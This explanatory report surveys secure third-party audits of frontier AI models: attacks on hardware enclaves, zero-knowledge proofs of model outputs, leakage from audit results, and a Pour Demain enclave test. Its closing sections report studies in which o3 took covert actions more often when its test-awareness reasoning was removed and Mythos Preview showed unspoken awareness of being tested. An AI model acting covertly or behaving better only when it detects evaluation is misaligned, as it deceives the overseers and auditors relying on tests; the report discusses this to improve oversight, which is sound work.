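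Two attacks on older servers, WireTap and Battering RAM, had already shown that someone with physical access could defeat Intel's earlier enclave technology, SGX. Intel acknowledges that both can expose its attestation keys. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that software or firmware updates can't fix the weakness. Intel advised customers to protect their machines physically and said a memory encryption feature in some of its processors could add protection.

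In September 2026, less than three weeks after Google announced the Gemini pilot, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) published *DDRop*, which describes an attack directly relevant to the pilot's hardware. The attack exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. Without it, the processor can decrypt data in memory but can't tell whether the data is the latest version or an old one. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and control of the software that hosts the enclaves.

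The researchers forged an attestation report on Intel TDX, which the pilot used, so a program with a backdoor could pass as the one both sides had approved. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's protected memory. An optional, stronger mode prevents this but not the forgery. The effect on AMD's chips is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD accepted the findings but said the attack falls outside their threat models, the lists of dangers their products should withstand. The researchers say no simple software patch is possible.

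The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its customers. In an audit, however, the machine may belong to the developer or the auditor, and the enclave has to protect each one's secrets from the other. If the developer hosts the machine, the questions and the result are at risk, and if the auditor hosts it, the weights are. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that strongly recommends enclaves for the weights of the most dangerous models, but requires them to include protection against physical attacks. Chips whose makers don't promise protection against such attacks meet this condition only in a well-guarded building.

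Chipmakers decide partly for business reasons which attacks their threat models cover. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released updates in December 2025 after researchers reported another physical attack, this time on its security processor, even though it considered the attack out of scope. Governments and large developers that want to use enclaves for audits could press chipmakers to address other out-of-scope attacks, although flaws in the memory hardware are harder to correct.

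### Attacks through software alone

Guarding the building doesn't stop a host from attacking the enclave through software. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports. It worked every time in the researchers' tests and required no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's technology with the same consequences.

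Makers do treat flaws of this kind as their responsibility. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates for what appears to be the flaw behind Fabricked. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so an auditor can refuse to send its questions to a machine without the update. This works only for flaws the maker already knows about.

A host may also learn secrets without defeating the encryption. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google found that a cloud host can infer sensitive data from a TDX enclave by observing how the enclave uses shared parts of the processor. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), says programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance when writing enclave software. Someone therefore also has to check an audit's inference code and test code for such leaks, including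 any parts that one side has blacked out.

The connection to the enclave is another weak point. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert the connection after a successful attestation, so the user checks a genuine enclave but encrypts data for a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages. An auditor whose connection was diverted could expose all its questions to the attacker even if the enclave worked correctly.

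Some of these risks would be lower in a jointly run facility where the two sides loaded their files over a direct cable. They could also record the certificate of the facility's chip and reject attestation reports from any other. Otherwise, someone who stole an attestation key from one genuine chip could use it to pass off a fake enclave elsewhere as real. An audit with these precautions would be slower and more expensive than one in a rented cloud enclave, but they would be worthwhile for a model whose theft would do lasting harm.

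## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

An enclave's report is only as trustworthy as the chip that signed it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a calculation correctly without relying on any special chip. The developer runs the model on its own machines, keeps the weights there, and sends the auditor a file of numbers that it could not feasibly have produced if the result were false.

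### What the developer proves

The developer acts as the prover and the auditor as the verifier. Luck and colleagues list three properties the proof needs. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true statement if both sides follow the procedure. Soundness means a prover who makes a false statement has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data except that the statement is true.

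In an audit, the developer's basic claim is that the model behind a published commitment gives output y on input x. More exactly, the developer claims to know a weights file W and a random number ρ such that Commit(W; ρ) equals the published value and the agreed program, run with W on x, gives y. The commitment, the program, x and y are public, while W, ρ and the activations stay hidden. A developer that secretly runs another model can't complete the proof, because that model doesn't match the commitment.

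The public part still reveals a good deal about the model. The program shows the model's architecture, and Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation of their own system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The auditor can also learn whatever can be inferred about the model from the output.

In many proof systems the verifier sends the prover random challenges. The prover can usually replace these with a hash of its earlier messages, because it can't control the hash's output. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check years later, so a regulator doesn't have to take the auditor's word for the result.

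Proofs labeled "ZK" are not always zero-knowledge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the cryptocurrency world often use the label for proofs that are merely short. Such a proof may be sound and still reveal something about the model's weights.

### Turning a neural network into whole-number arithmetic

Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies every weight and input by a scale and rounds the result. For example, a unit with the weights 0.5 and −1 and the inputs 2 and 3 gives −2. With a scale of 10, the calculation becomes 5 × 20 − 10 × 30 = −200. Each product includes the scale twice, so the program has to divide the result by 10 to return to a scale of 10. This gives −20, which stands for −2.

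Most divisions leave a remainder, so the proof has to cover the rounding too. In the method of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the developer shows that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number by proving that 2a + c = 2c × b + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c. For 18/5, or 3.6, the left side is 41. The correct answer, 4, leaves r = 1. A false answer of 3 would need r = 11, which is outside the allowed range of 0 to 9.

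Greater precision makes the proof slower. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved one training step of MobileNet v2, a small image recognition model, on a single image. This took 47.5 seconds with a precision scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds with a scale of 32,768, so on average the time nearly doubled each time the scale doubled.

Some steps in a neural network can't easily be written as additions and multiplications. For example, many networks replace every negative activation with zero. The two sides can agree on a lookup table for this step, with rows such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The developer then proves that each hidden input-output pair appears in the table, without revealing which row it matches. Other tables cover the exponentials that turn a language model's scores into probabilities.

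A developer could also exploit the arithmetic in these proofs. To keep numbers small, proof systems record only the remainder after division by a large prime. If the prime were 97, the numbers 3 and 100 would look the same, and a developer could pass one off as the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that no intermediate result is large enough to cause this confusion.

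Rounding changes the model slightly. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, had the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3 per cent of positions in a collection of Wikipedia articles. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The loss of ability is small, but the proof applies only to the whole-number version. An auditor who wants the proof to cover the public service must require the developer to run that version there too.

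### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An auditor can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a product with much less computation than repeating the multiplication would take.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the developer claims that it is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The auditor picks a random vector, such as (2, 3), and does three short multiplications:

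1. B times (2, 3) is (28, 38).
2. A times (28, 38) is (104, 236).
3. C times (2, 3) is (104, 239).

If C were the true product, the last two results would be equal. The auditor has found the error without multiplying A by B.

The auditor would have missed this error only if the second number in the vector had been 0. If the auditor picks each number at random from 0 to 96, the chance of this is 1 in 97. The chance is no higher for any other wrong matrix, because once the other numbers in the vector are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry makes the errors in that row cancel out. After k checks with fresh random vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most (1/97)ᵏ, which for five checks is about 1 in 8.6 billion.

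The savings grow with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one random check takes about 50 million. The developer must commit to C before it learns the vector, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

### Hiding the matrices

The auditor in this example sees all three matrices. To keep them secret, the developer sends commitments instead, and the two sides then need a way to check the arithmetic without opening the commitments. The usual solution is to mix each hidden number with a random one, called a mask.

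Suppose the developer has two hidden numbers, x = 5 and y = 15, and wants to prove that y is three times x. Both sides keep only remainders after division by 97. They use commitments that anyone can add together to get a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers.

The developer commits to x, y, a random mask of 40, and 23, which is the remainder when three times the mask is divided by 97. The auditor picks a random challenge, say 2. The developer opens the combined commitments to reveal 50, which is 40 + 2 × 5, and 53, which is 23 + 2 × 15. The auditor multiplies 50 by 3 and checks that the result, 150, also leaves a remainder of 53 when divided by 97.

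The auditor learns nothing about x from the number 50, because for every possible x, some mask would produce 50. If y were not three times x, the developer could pass the check for at most one of the 97 possible challenges. Proving a claim about the product of two hidden numbers takes more steps but uses the same principle.

Real systems check whole matrices with a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a large table of numbers to a claim about a single value that the developer calculates from the table at a random point. If the developer reveals these values without masks, each one gives the auditor an equation about the weights. Sable doesn't use masks, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He therefore recommends Sable, as built, for open models.

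### Proofs of training and evaluation

ZkAudit, a system Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented in 2024, covers both a model's training and later questions about it. The developer commits to its training data and proves, one batch at a time, that the final weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then name any function of the data and weights, such as whether the training set contains a certain copyrighted work. The developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct.

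Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, and the researchers estimated that an audit could cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. But these models were small. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the version of MobileNet v2 that ZkAudit used as having 3.5 million weights. It also cites a later system, Kaizen, that needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with 10.1 million weights. At that speed, a training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove, and a large language model has thousands of times as many weights.

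Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by not proving the training at all. Although they call their method a "proof of training", it proves how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score.

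The score could be the model's average error when it predicts the next word of a medical text, the difference between its errors on texts about two groups of people, or how readily it refuses harmful requests. The architecture, test texts and score are public, while the weights and activations stay hidden. The proof doesn't show what data the developer trained on, so it can't settle a copyright dispute the way ZkAudit could.

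For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds on one graphics processor, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. The reported proving time for a model with 13 billion weights is 131 seconds. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once. These times are estimates, because the researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results. A complete proof of a real model could take longer.

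### Proofs of a language model's answers

Sable proves a complete reply, including the random choice of each token and the decision to stop. Solberg proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. For 16,384 tokens, proving took 398 seconds.

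FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights, which Sable does not. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token. On one H100 processor, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second when it proves 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, so the batch takes a little under four minutes. By default, each proof covers only the most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard, and FlashProve can't detect whether someone has cut a reply short. Solberg, the source of these figures, is a competitor but grants that FlashProve is ahead of Sable in secrecy, proof size and speed on models of this type.

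FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before the developer needs a new one. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit because each proof uses fresh masks. The design also skips any part of the model that a given answer doesn't use. But the developer has to store about 32 extra bytes for each weight, or about 24 terabytes for a model with 744 billion weights.

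Proving speed depends heavily on the method and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proofs for three sizes of GPT-2, an old model much smaller than today's, took between 104 and 526 seconds for just 16 tokens on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to prove a model's computation layer by layer. Each layer's proof is under 4 kilobytes however wide the layer is, so the proof's size doesn't reveal the width.

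### Checking a random path through the model

A developer can save nearly all of the proving time if the auditor accepts a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to every activation the model computes for an answer. The auditor picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the weights and the previous layer's activations. The auditor then picks one of those activations at random and checks it the same way, and so on back to the input.

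Committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, took 5.8 milliseconds. An earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce its proof on the same machine. The new proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, but takes only 12 milliseconds to check.

The method relies on different models having noticeably different activations. Anchuri and colleagues tested this on two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, one that told dogs from cats and one that told dogs from squirrels. They put 3,522 pictures of dogs through both and followed 50 random paths for each picture. On every path, the second model's activations did not fit the first model's weights. They got the same result when they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 25 short texts. They also tried several ways of forging activations, and none worked.

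These experiments are good evidence that the method can catch a company that substitutes a clearly different model, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a developer that alters a calculation in only a few places. In a layer with 4,096 units, one path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through a single altered unit, so the auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues say that protecting against every kind of forgery remains an open problem.

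The method also reveals the weights and activations along each path, so it isn't zero-knowledge. The paper suggests giving a zero-knowledge proof for the chosen path alone, which should still be much faster than proving the whole calculation.

### How far proofs are from the largest models

| System | Weights in the model | What one proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Hides the weights? |
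|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million | One training step on one image | 47.5 to 328 s | 10 ms | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Score on 512 tokens | 131 s (estimate) | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | Text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | Next token after 1,024 tokens | About 220 s for 24 proofs | Not given | Yes |
| Random paths | 7 billion | One path through the model | 5.8 ms | 12 ms | No |

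The number of weights is no longer the main obstacle to proving a short answer. FlashProve's model is more than half the size of a 744-billion-weight model, but uses only about 4 per cent of its weights for each token. Proving an answer from a model that used more weights per token would take correspondingly longer.

Long texts are a harder problem. An AI agent that works for hours can read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens, while the longest text in Solberg's tests had 16,384. Part of a language model's work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as much of this work. At 16,384 tokens, it already made up about half of the total. An agent also uses outside tools, and a proof about the model doesn't show that a web page or another program gave the agent a genuine reply.

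Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it, so a company would need dozens of times as much hardware. An auditor could instead check a random sample. Proofs of 300 answers would cost about $19 at Solberg's price. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs suit audits on demand, and that cheaper methods can be enough for other uses.

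### Whether a valid proof certifies a safe model

A sound proof certifies that a model got a certain score on a certain test. Luck and colleagues show that it may reveal little about how the model behaves afterwards. They imagine an insurance company that saves money by denying claims. An auditor requires the company's model to be right in at least 95 per cent of test cases, and the company proves that it is. If the company knew the test cases before it committed to the model, the model could still deny almost every real claim.

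In one set of experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy and then get less than 30 per cent right on fresh cases from the same source. Another model appeared to treat men and women equally in the audit but treated them almost as differently as possible afterwards. The cryptography worked in each case, but the assumption that the developer had settled on the model without knowing the test was false. Knowing only part of the test was sometimes enough to produce a misleading audit result.

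Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the researchers describe their results on neural networks as preliminary. The exact figures may therefore not apply to a chatbot, but the logical gap still does, because a proof about fixed test questions doesn't establish how any model will answer other questions.

Two plausible safeguards also fail. A proof that the developer trained the model correctly doesn't protect the auditor, because the developer chooses the training data, and correct training on misleading data still gives a misleading model. Luck and colleagues found that common statistical tests comparing the training data with the test data can also miss the problem.

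Luck and colleagues' main fix is to have the auditor draw fresh test cases at random only after the developer has committed to the model, as Liang and colleagues also do. They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. If the auditor draws n cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than a margin of δ is at most 2e^(−2nδ²).

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of no more than 5 per cent. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to 7 per cent. There is then less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing a model whose true rate is 5 per cent or less, or of passing one whose true rate is above 9 per cent. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

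At the speed Solberg reports for FlashProve, zero-knowledge proofs are practical for some audits. One processor could prove 10,000 multiple-choice answers in about 26 hours, if each answer is a single token after a 1,024-token question. Long written answers would take far more computation.

The repair doesn't yet work for privacy. Developers can train a model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one person in the data. Luck and colleagues show that a developer who controls the data can obtain a valid certificate that greatly overstates this protection. They suggest that trusted outsiders could vouch for the data or each person could sign their own record, but leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

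Even a well-run audit of this kind measures average behaviour, but safety often depends on rare cases. Random questions will usually miss a rare hidden trigger, and people who want to misuse a model search for the questions it handles badly. The auditor therefore also needs to choose difficult questions deliberately. A proof can confirm the model's answers to those questions, but not that the auditor thought of the right ones. It also doesn't cover system prompts, filters or tools unless the statement being proved includes them.

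### What each side has to trust

Both sides of an enclave audit must trust the chip's maker and whoever guards the machine, but a zero-knowledge proof removes this need. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and the developer gains nothing by tampering with its own hardware.

An auditor who accepts a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions. The commitments that Liang and colleagues use would not bind a developer that had a powerful enough quantum computer, so it could forge results. Sable relies on hash functions, which researchers expect to resist such computers much better. One version of ZkAudit also depends on secret numbers from a setup procedure with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no setup.

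The auditor must still confirm that the program in the statement is the one both sides agreed on, and someone must read the checking program for bugs that could let a false proof through. Solberg reports that FlashProve's makers verified their protocol with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the code that implements it.

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs also fail differently. An attacker who defeats an enclave may get the weights or the questions and also forge the result. If someone finds a soundness flaw in a proof system, the developer can forge results, but its weights stay secret. A flaw in the masks would be worse for the developer, because every proof it had already published could reveal something about the weights.

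The main disadvantage of a proof is that the developer sees the auditor's questions, because it has to run the model on them. Luck and colleagues' procedure and zkLLMPoT both give the developer the test data, so the auditor can safely use each question only once. This matters little if the auditor can easily generate thousands of new questions, but an auditor with a few hundred questions written by weapons experts would be better off with an enclave. The two sides could also produce the proof inside an enclave, with the overhead of both methods. The questions would then stay secret as long as the chip was secure, and the developer couldn't forge the result even if the chip was compromised.

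## What the results of an audit reveal

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights while an audit runs, but the auditor still has to receive some results, which depend on the weights. Leakage is whatever someone can infer about a hidden file from results they are allowed to see.

Leakage through a model's answers differs from theft of the model file. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Better control of the file could have prevented that. But if an auditor works out the width of a model's layers from its answers, without breaking into anything, only limits on those answers would have helped.

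Distillation, or training an imitation on a model's answers, is harder to classify. Hurel and colleagues count it as model theft because it can produce a working substitute. In this report it counts as leakage, because the imitator never obtains the original file.

### From one bit to gradients

The table ranks the possible outputs of an audit roughly by how much they can reveal. The sizes are for an imaginary model with 80 layers, 6,000 values per layer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, with each number stored in two bytes.

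| Output | Size | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | Whether the model passed |
| Score from 0 to 1,000 | About 10 bits | How close it came to the limit |
| Full text | About 4 bytes per token | Behaviour to imitate, hazardous content, memorised training data |
| Probabilities of all tokens | 200 kilobytes per token | Width of the layers, part of the last layer, better material for imitation |
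| Activations of all layers | 960 kilobytes per token | How the model processes a text, and in some cases the weights of single steps |
| Gradients | 12 kilobytes per token for the input, or one number for every weight | How the output responds to each small change |

Even one-bit answers can together reveal details of a model. Suppose an auditor may ask any yes-or-no question and wants to know the width of the model's layers, which is between 1 and 16,384. The auditor asks whether it is greater than 8,192, then halves the remaining range with each new question, and knows the exact width after 14 answers. A single bit can also be sensitive, for example if it confirms that the training data included a certain pirated book. The developer therefore has to review the questions as well as the size of the replies.

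Gradients reveal more about a model than activations do, even though input gradients take up less space. In the unit with two inputs and the weights 0.5 and −1, raising the first input by 1 raises the output by 0.5, and raising the second by 1 lowers the output by 1. The gradient is therefore 0.5 and −1, the same as the weights. In a deep network, each gradient combines the weights of many layers, so nobody can read the weights off directly, but it still contains much more information about the model than one answer does.

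Results can also expose the auditor's secrets. If a developer knows the questions and receives a new score after every attempt, it can eventually work out the answer key by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rises.

### What outsiders have recovered

Token probabilities can reveal a layer's width because the last layer turns a small set of activations into a score for every word. Suppose a model has only two activations before this step and a vocabulary of three words. The first word's score is the first activation, the second word's is the second activation, and the third word's is their sum. Activations of 2 and 3 give the scores 2, 3 and 5, while 4 and 1 give 4, 1 and 5. An outsider who sees only the scores can see that the third is always the sum of the other two. Only two numbers can vary freely, so the layer must be two wide. In the imaginary model, 100,000 scores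 would vary in only 6,000 independent ways.

Hurel and colleagues cite research by Nicholas Carlini and others that used a commercial language model's outputs to steal part of the model. Earlier work by Carlini's group recovered some of GPT-2's training data. Both attacks caused real losses, but neither came close to extracting a complete set of weights.

Distillation may do more commercial damage. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used many automated queries to distil OpenAI's models. According to Hurel and colleagues, the allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary API, not a break-in. If any customer can collect answers this way, the answers given to auditors add little to the risk of distillation for a model already on sale, because auditors usually need far fewer answers than an imitator does.

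The risk is greater for an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Transcripts of a model explaining how to make a weapon are dangerous even if they reveal nothing about its weights. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to bypass them, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked.

Hurel and colleagues, writing in May 2026, caution that some of the threats they describe are still hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. They give no example of someone recovering all of a large model's weights from its outputs. They also warn that seemingly low-risk access can help an attacker take a more serious step.

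### When the results are as large as the model

The imaginary model produces 80 × 6,000 × 2 = 960,000 bytes of activations per token. About 775,000 tokens would produce 744 gigabytes, the size of a model file with 744 billion one-byte weights. An audit with 1,000 questions would reach this total if each question and its answer came to 775 tokens together.

An auditor with 744 gigabytes of activations may not have enough information to work out the weights. Suppose the auditor knows that a unit multiplies its two inputs by hidden weights a and b and adds the results. Inputs of 2 and 3 give −2, so 2a + 3b = −2, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights. Inputs of 4 and 6 give −4. The auditor has twice as much data but has learned nothing more, because this is the same equation multiplied by two. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −0.5, so a + b = −0.5, and only a = 0.5 and b = −1 fit both this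 equation and the first.

A language model's activations contain a lot of this repetition, because similar texts produce similar activations. Its layers also include steps other than multiplication and addition, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These steps make the equations much harder to solve, especially if the auditor sees only the values at the end of each layer.

A smaller amount of data can still expose some of a model's weights if it includes the numbers immediately before and after a matrix multiplication. A matrix with 6,000 rows and 6,000 columns has 36 million weights, and each token gives the auditor 6,000 equations. About 6,000 sufficiently varied tokens would determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. The numbers needed would take up only 144 megabytes, twice the size of the matrix itself.

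Total volume matters most if the auditor can run its own code. The auditor's program could copy the weights and label them as activations, and an allowance of 744 gigabytes would fit the entire file. A cap well below the size of the model prevents a complete copy, as bandwidth caps against theft do. If the developer allows more than that, it has to control which numbers the auditor's program can read.

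### Instruments, exit and location

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, combines these two kinds of control. The model runs in an enclave, and the auditor examines it with a standard set of instruments that provide useful measurements without revealing the weights. All results leave through a controlled exit that limits how much information anyone could extract.

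Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a similar system. Its Alejandro Tlaie had already argued for tests that examine a model's internals in a paper with Jimmy Farrell, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also discuss how to make such tests secure. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four instruments in Pour Demain's design:

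- **Activation capture** records the model's internal values as it reads and writes.
- **Steering** changes some of these values to strengthen or suppress an idea and see how the answer changes.
- **Expert-routing analysis** shows which parts of the model handle each token, in models that use only some of their weights at a time.
- **Input gradients** show which parts of a question affect the answer most.

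The auditor can often use a lot of data inside the enclave and take out very little. For example, it can train a probe, a small program that detects a particular pattern in the activations. Suppose three activations are 2, −1 and 3, and the probe's weights are 1, 0 and 2. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, which gives 8. If the auditor has found that scores above 5 usually mean the model is treating the prompt as a test, only a "yes" has to leave the enclave. At one bit each, the results for 1,000 answers would fit in 125 bytes.

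Controls on what leaves the enclave also have to protect the auditor. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, point out that running a model in an enclave doesn't stop it from repeating secret inputs in its answers. They train the model not to repeat secrets word for word, and a monitor then rewords any output that still reveals too much. Their work concerns private documents, but an auditor's questions could leak the same way if the developer received the answers. Neither remedy suits an audit, because the extra training would change the model under test and the auditor needs the model's exact words as evidence. It would be better for the monitor to withhold any answer that might reveal too much and record that it did so.

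People can also control what an audit reveals. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial with GPT-2 in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute could each approve or veto every computation. This takes time, but standard instruments should help, since a developer could review an instrument once and then accept it in later audits.

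The 2026 proposal describes three ways to deploy the facility. Each divides trust differently, so a developer that rejects one may accept another. The location matters because the host is best placed to attack the enclave. The parties also have to decide who controls what information leaves the facility. A developer could block an embarrassing result and cite security, while an auditor could let too much out.

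According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the instruments. Given the recent attacks on enclave hardware, the first claim is too optimistic for a facility without strong physical security. The proposed small pilot facility is a sensible idea because it would show whether auditors can use the instruments to find real problems.

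### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain has tested part of its design with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. McCann-Sayles and Verma report on Tinfoil's website that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Pour Demain read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

With the tool attached, the enclave added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, according to the article's text. Its table gives 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1 itself and 6.7 per cent without the tool. The table also contains times in seconds, which appear to come from another model:

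| How the model ran | Without enclave | With enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One instruction at a time, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One instruction at a time, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Most of the extra delay comes from sending instructions to the graphics processor one at a time, rather than from vllm-lens itself. The main processor has to send hundreds of instructions to produce one token. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies activations with small pieces of Python code, which don't run during a replay, so the software has to send each instruction separately. In an enclave, encryption adds time to every message between the two processors, so sending hundreds of messages instead of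 one makes the enclave much slower.

The percentages leave out the largest slowdown. Running the model with the tool took 3.5 times as long as running it normally, even without an enclave, and almost five times as long with one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest replaying the recording for most layers and sending separate instructions only for those the auditor wants to examine. This could reduce both slowdowns, but they leave it to future work.

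Tinfoil's later tests suggest that 7 per cent is not typical of every enclave. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports that the enclave increased the time per token by about 30 per cent when the same kind of software handled many requests at once, and by over 100 per cent when it handled few. Software adapted to enclaves reduced the increase to about 1 per cent in the best case. Sending instructions one at a time added another 25 to 35 percentage points, which agrees well with the earlier test.

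They also measured training speed, which matters to auditors who want to fine-tune a model. On eight H200 chips, full fine-tuning of Gemma 4 31B ran 18 per cent slower in the enclave. A lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added weights ran 32 per cent slower, because the enclave's fixed overhead was spread over less computation. Most of these figures come from single runs by a company that sells enclaves, so independent replication would be useful.

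Even if the true costs were twice as high, they would probably be acceptable for an audit, which uses far less computing time than a public service. Security may be a greater concern. According to Verma and Drean, chips of the H200's generation don't encrypt the links between graphics processors, although newer Blackwell chips do. When a model is spread over eight H200s, its activations travel between them unencrypted, so the developer would want to guard the machine closely.

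### What tighter limits hide from the auditor

With the 6-megabyte daily cap from the earlier example, an auditor could take out a million words of text, but the full activations for only six tokens. Such a limit protects the developer well, but the auditor must then do nearly all its analysis inside the facility. If the instruments there are limited to approved probes, the auditor can confirm a suspicion but will have difficulty finding a problem that nobody thought to look for.

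Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, gives evidence that auditors can miss bad behaviour because some models recognise tests and behave better during them. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research removed passages in which the o3 model reasoned that it might be in a test, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

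Activations can also reveal suspicions that a model doesn't put into words. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, it found unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model mentioned this awareness only 0.8 per cent of the time. An auditor who could read only the text would have missed most of these cases. The exact rate is uncertain, because Anthropic more recently used a different method and found signs of unspoken awareness 16 per cent of the time.

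Developers have reasons to be cautious. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments complement a developer's internal safety processes but don't replace them, since internal teams know their own systems in depth. That knowledge is a good reason to keep testing internally, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the internal results are right. Google DeepMind's (2026) double-blind pilot points to a technical solution, but the evaluators worked from the model's answers, so the pilot didn't test whether a developer would let outsiders study the model's activations.

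Apollo Research and AVERI propose giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's evaluators, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works equally well. If a developer can make its model less aware of being tested, for example, outsiders should be able to do the same. Both organizations accept that this may have to happen in a protected, isolated environment. Apollo Research has an interest in wider access because it carries out such evaluations, but the proposal is reasonable because the developer has already built the tools for its own staff and knows what the tools can reveal.

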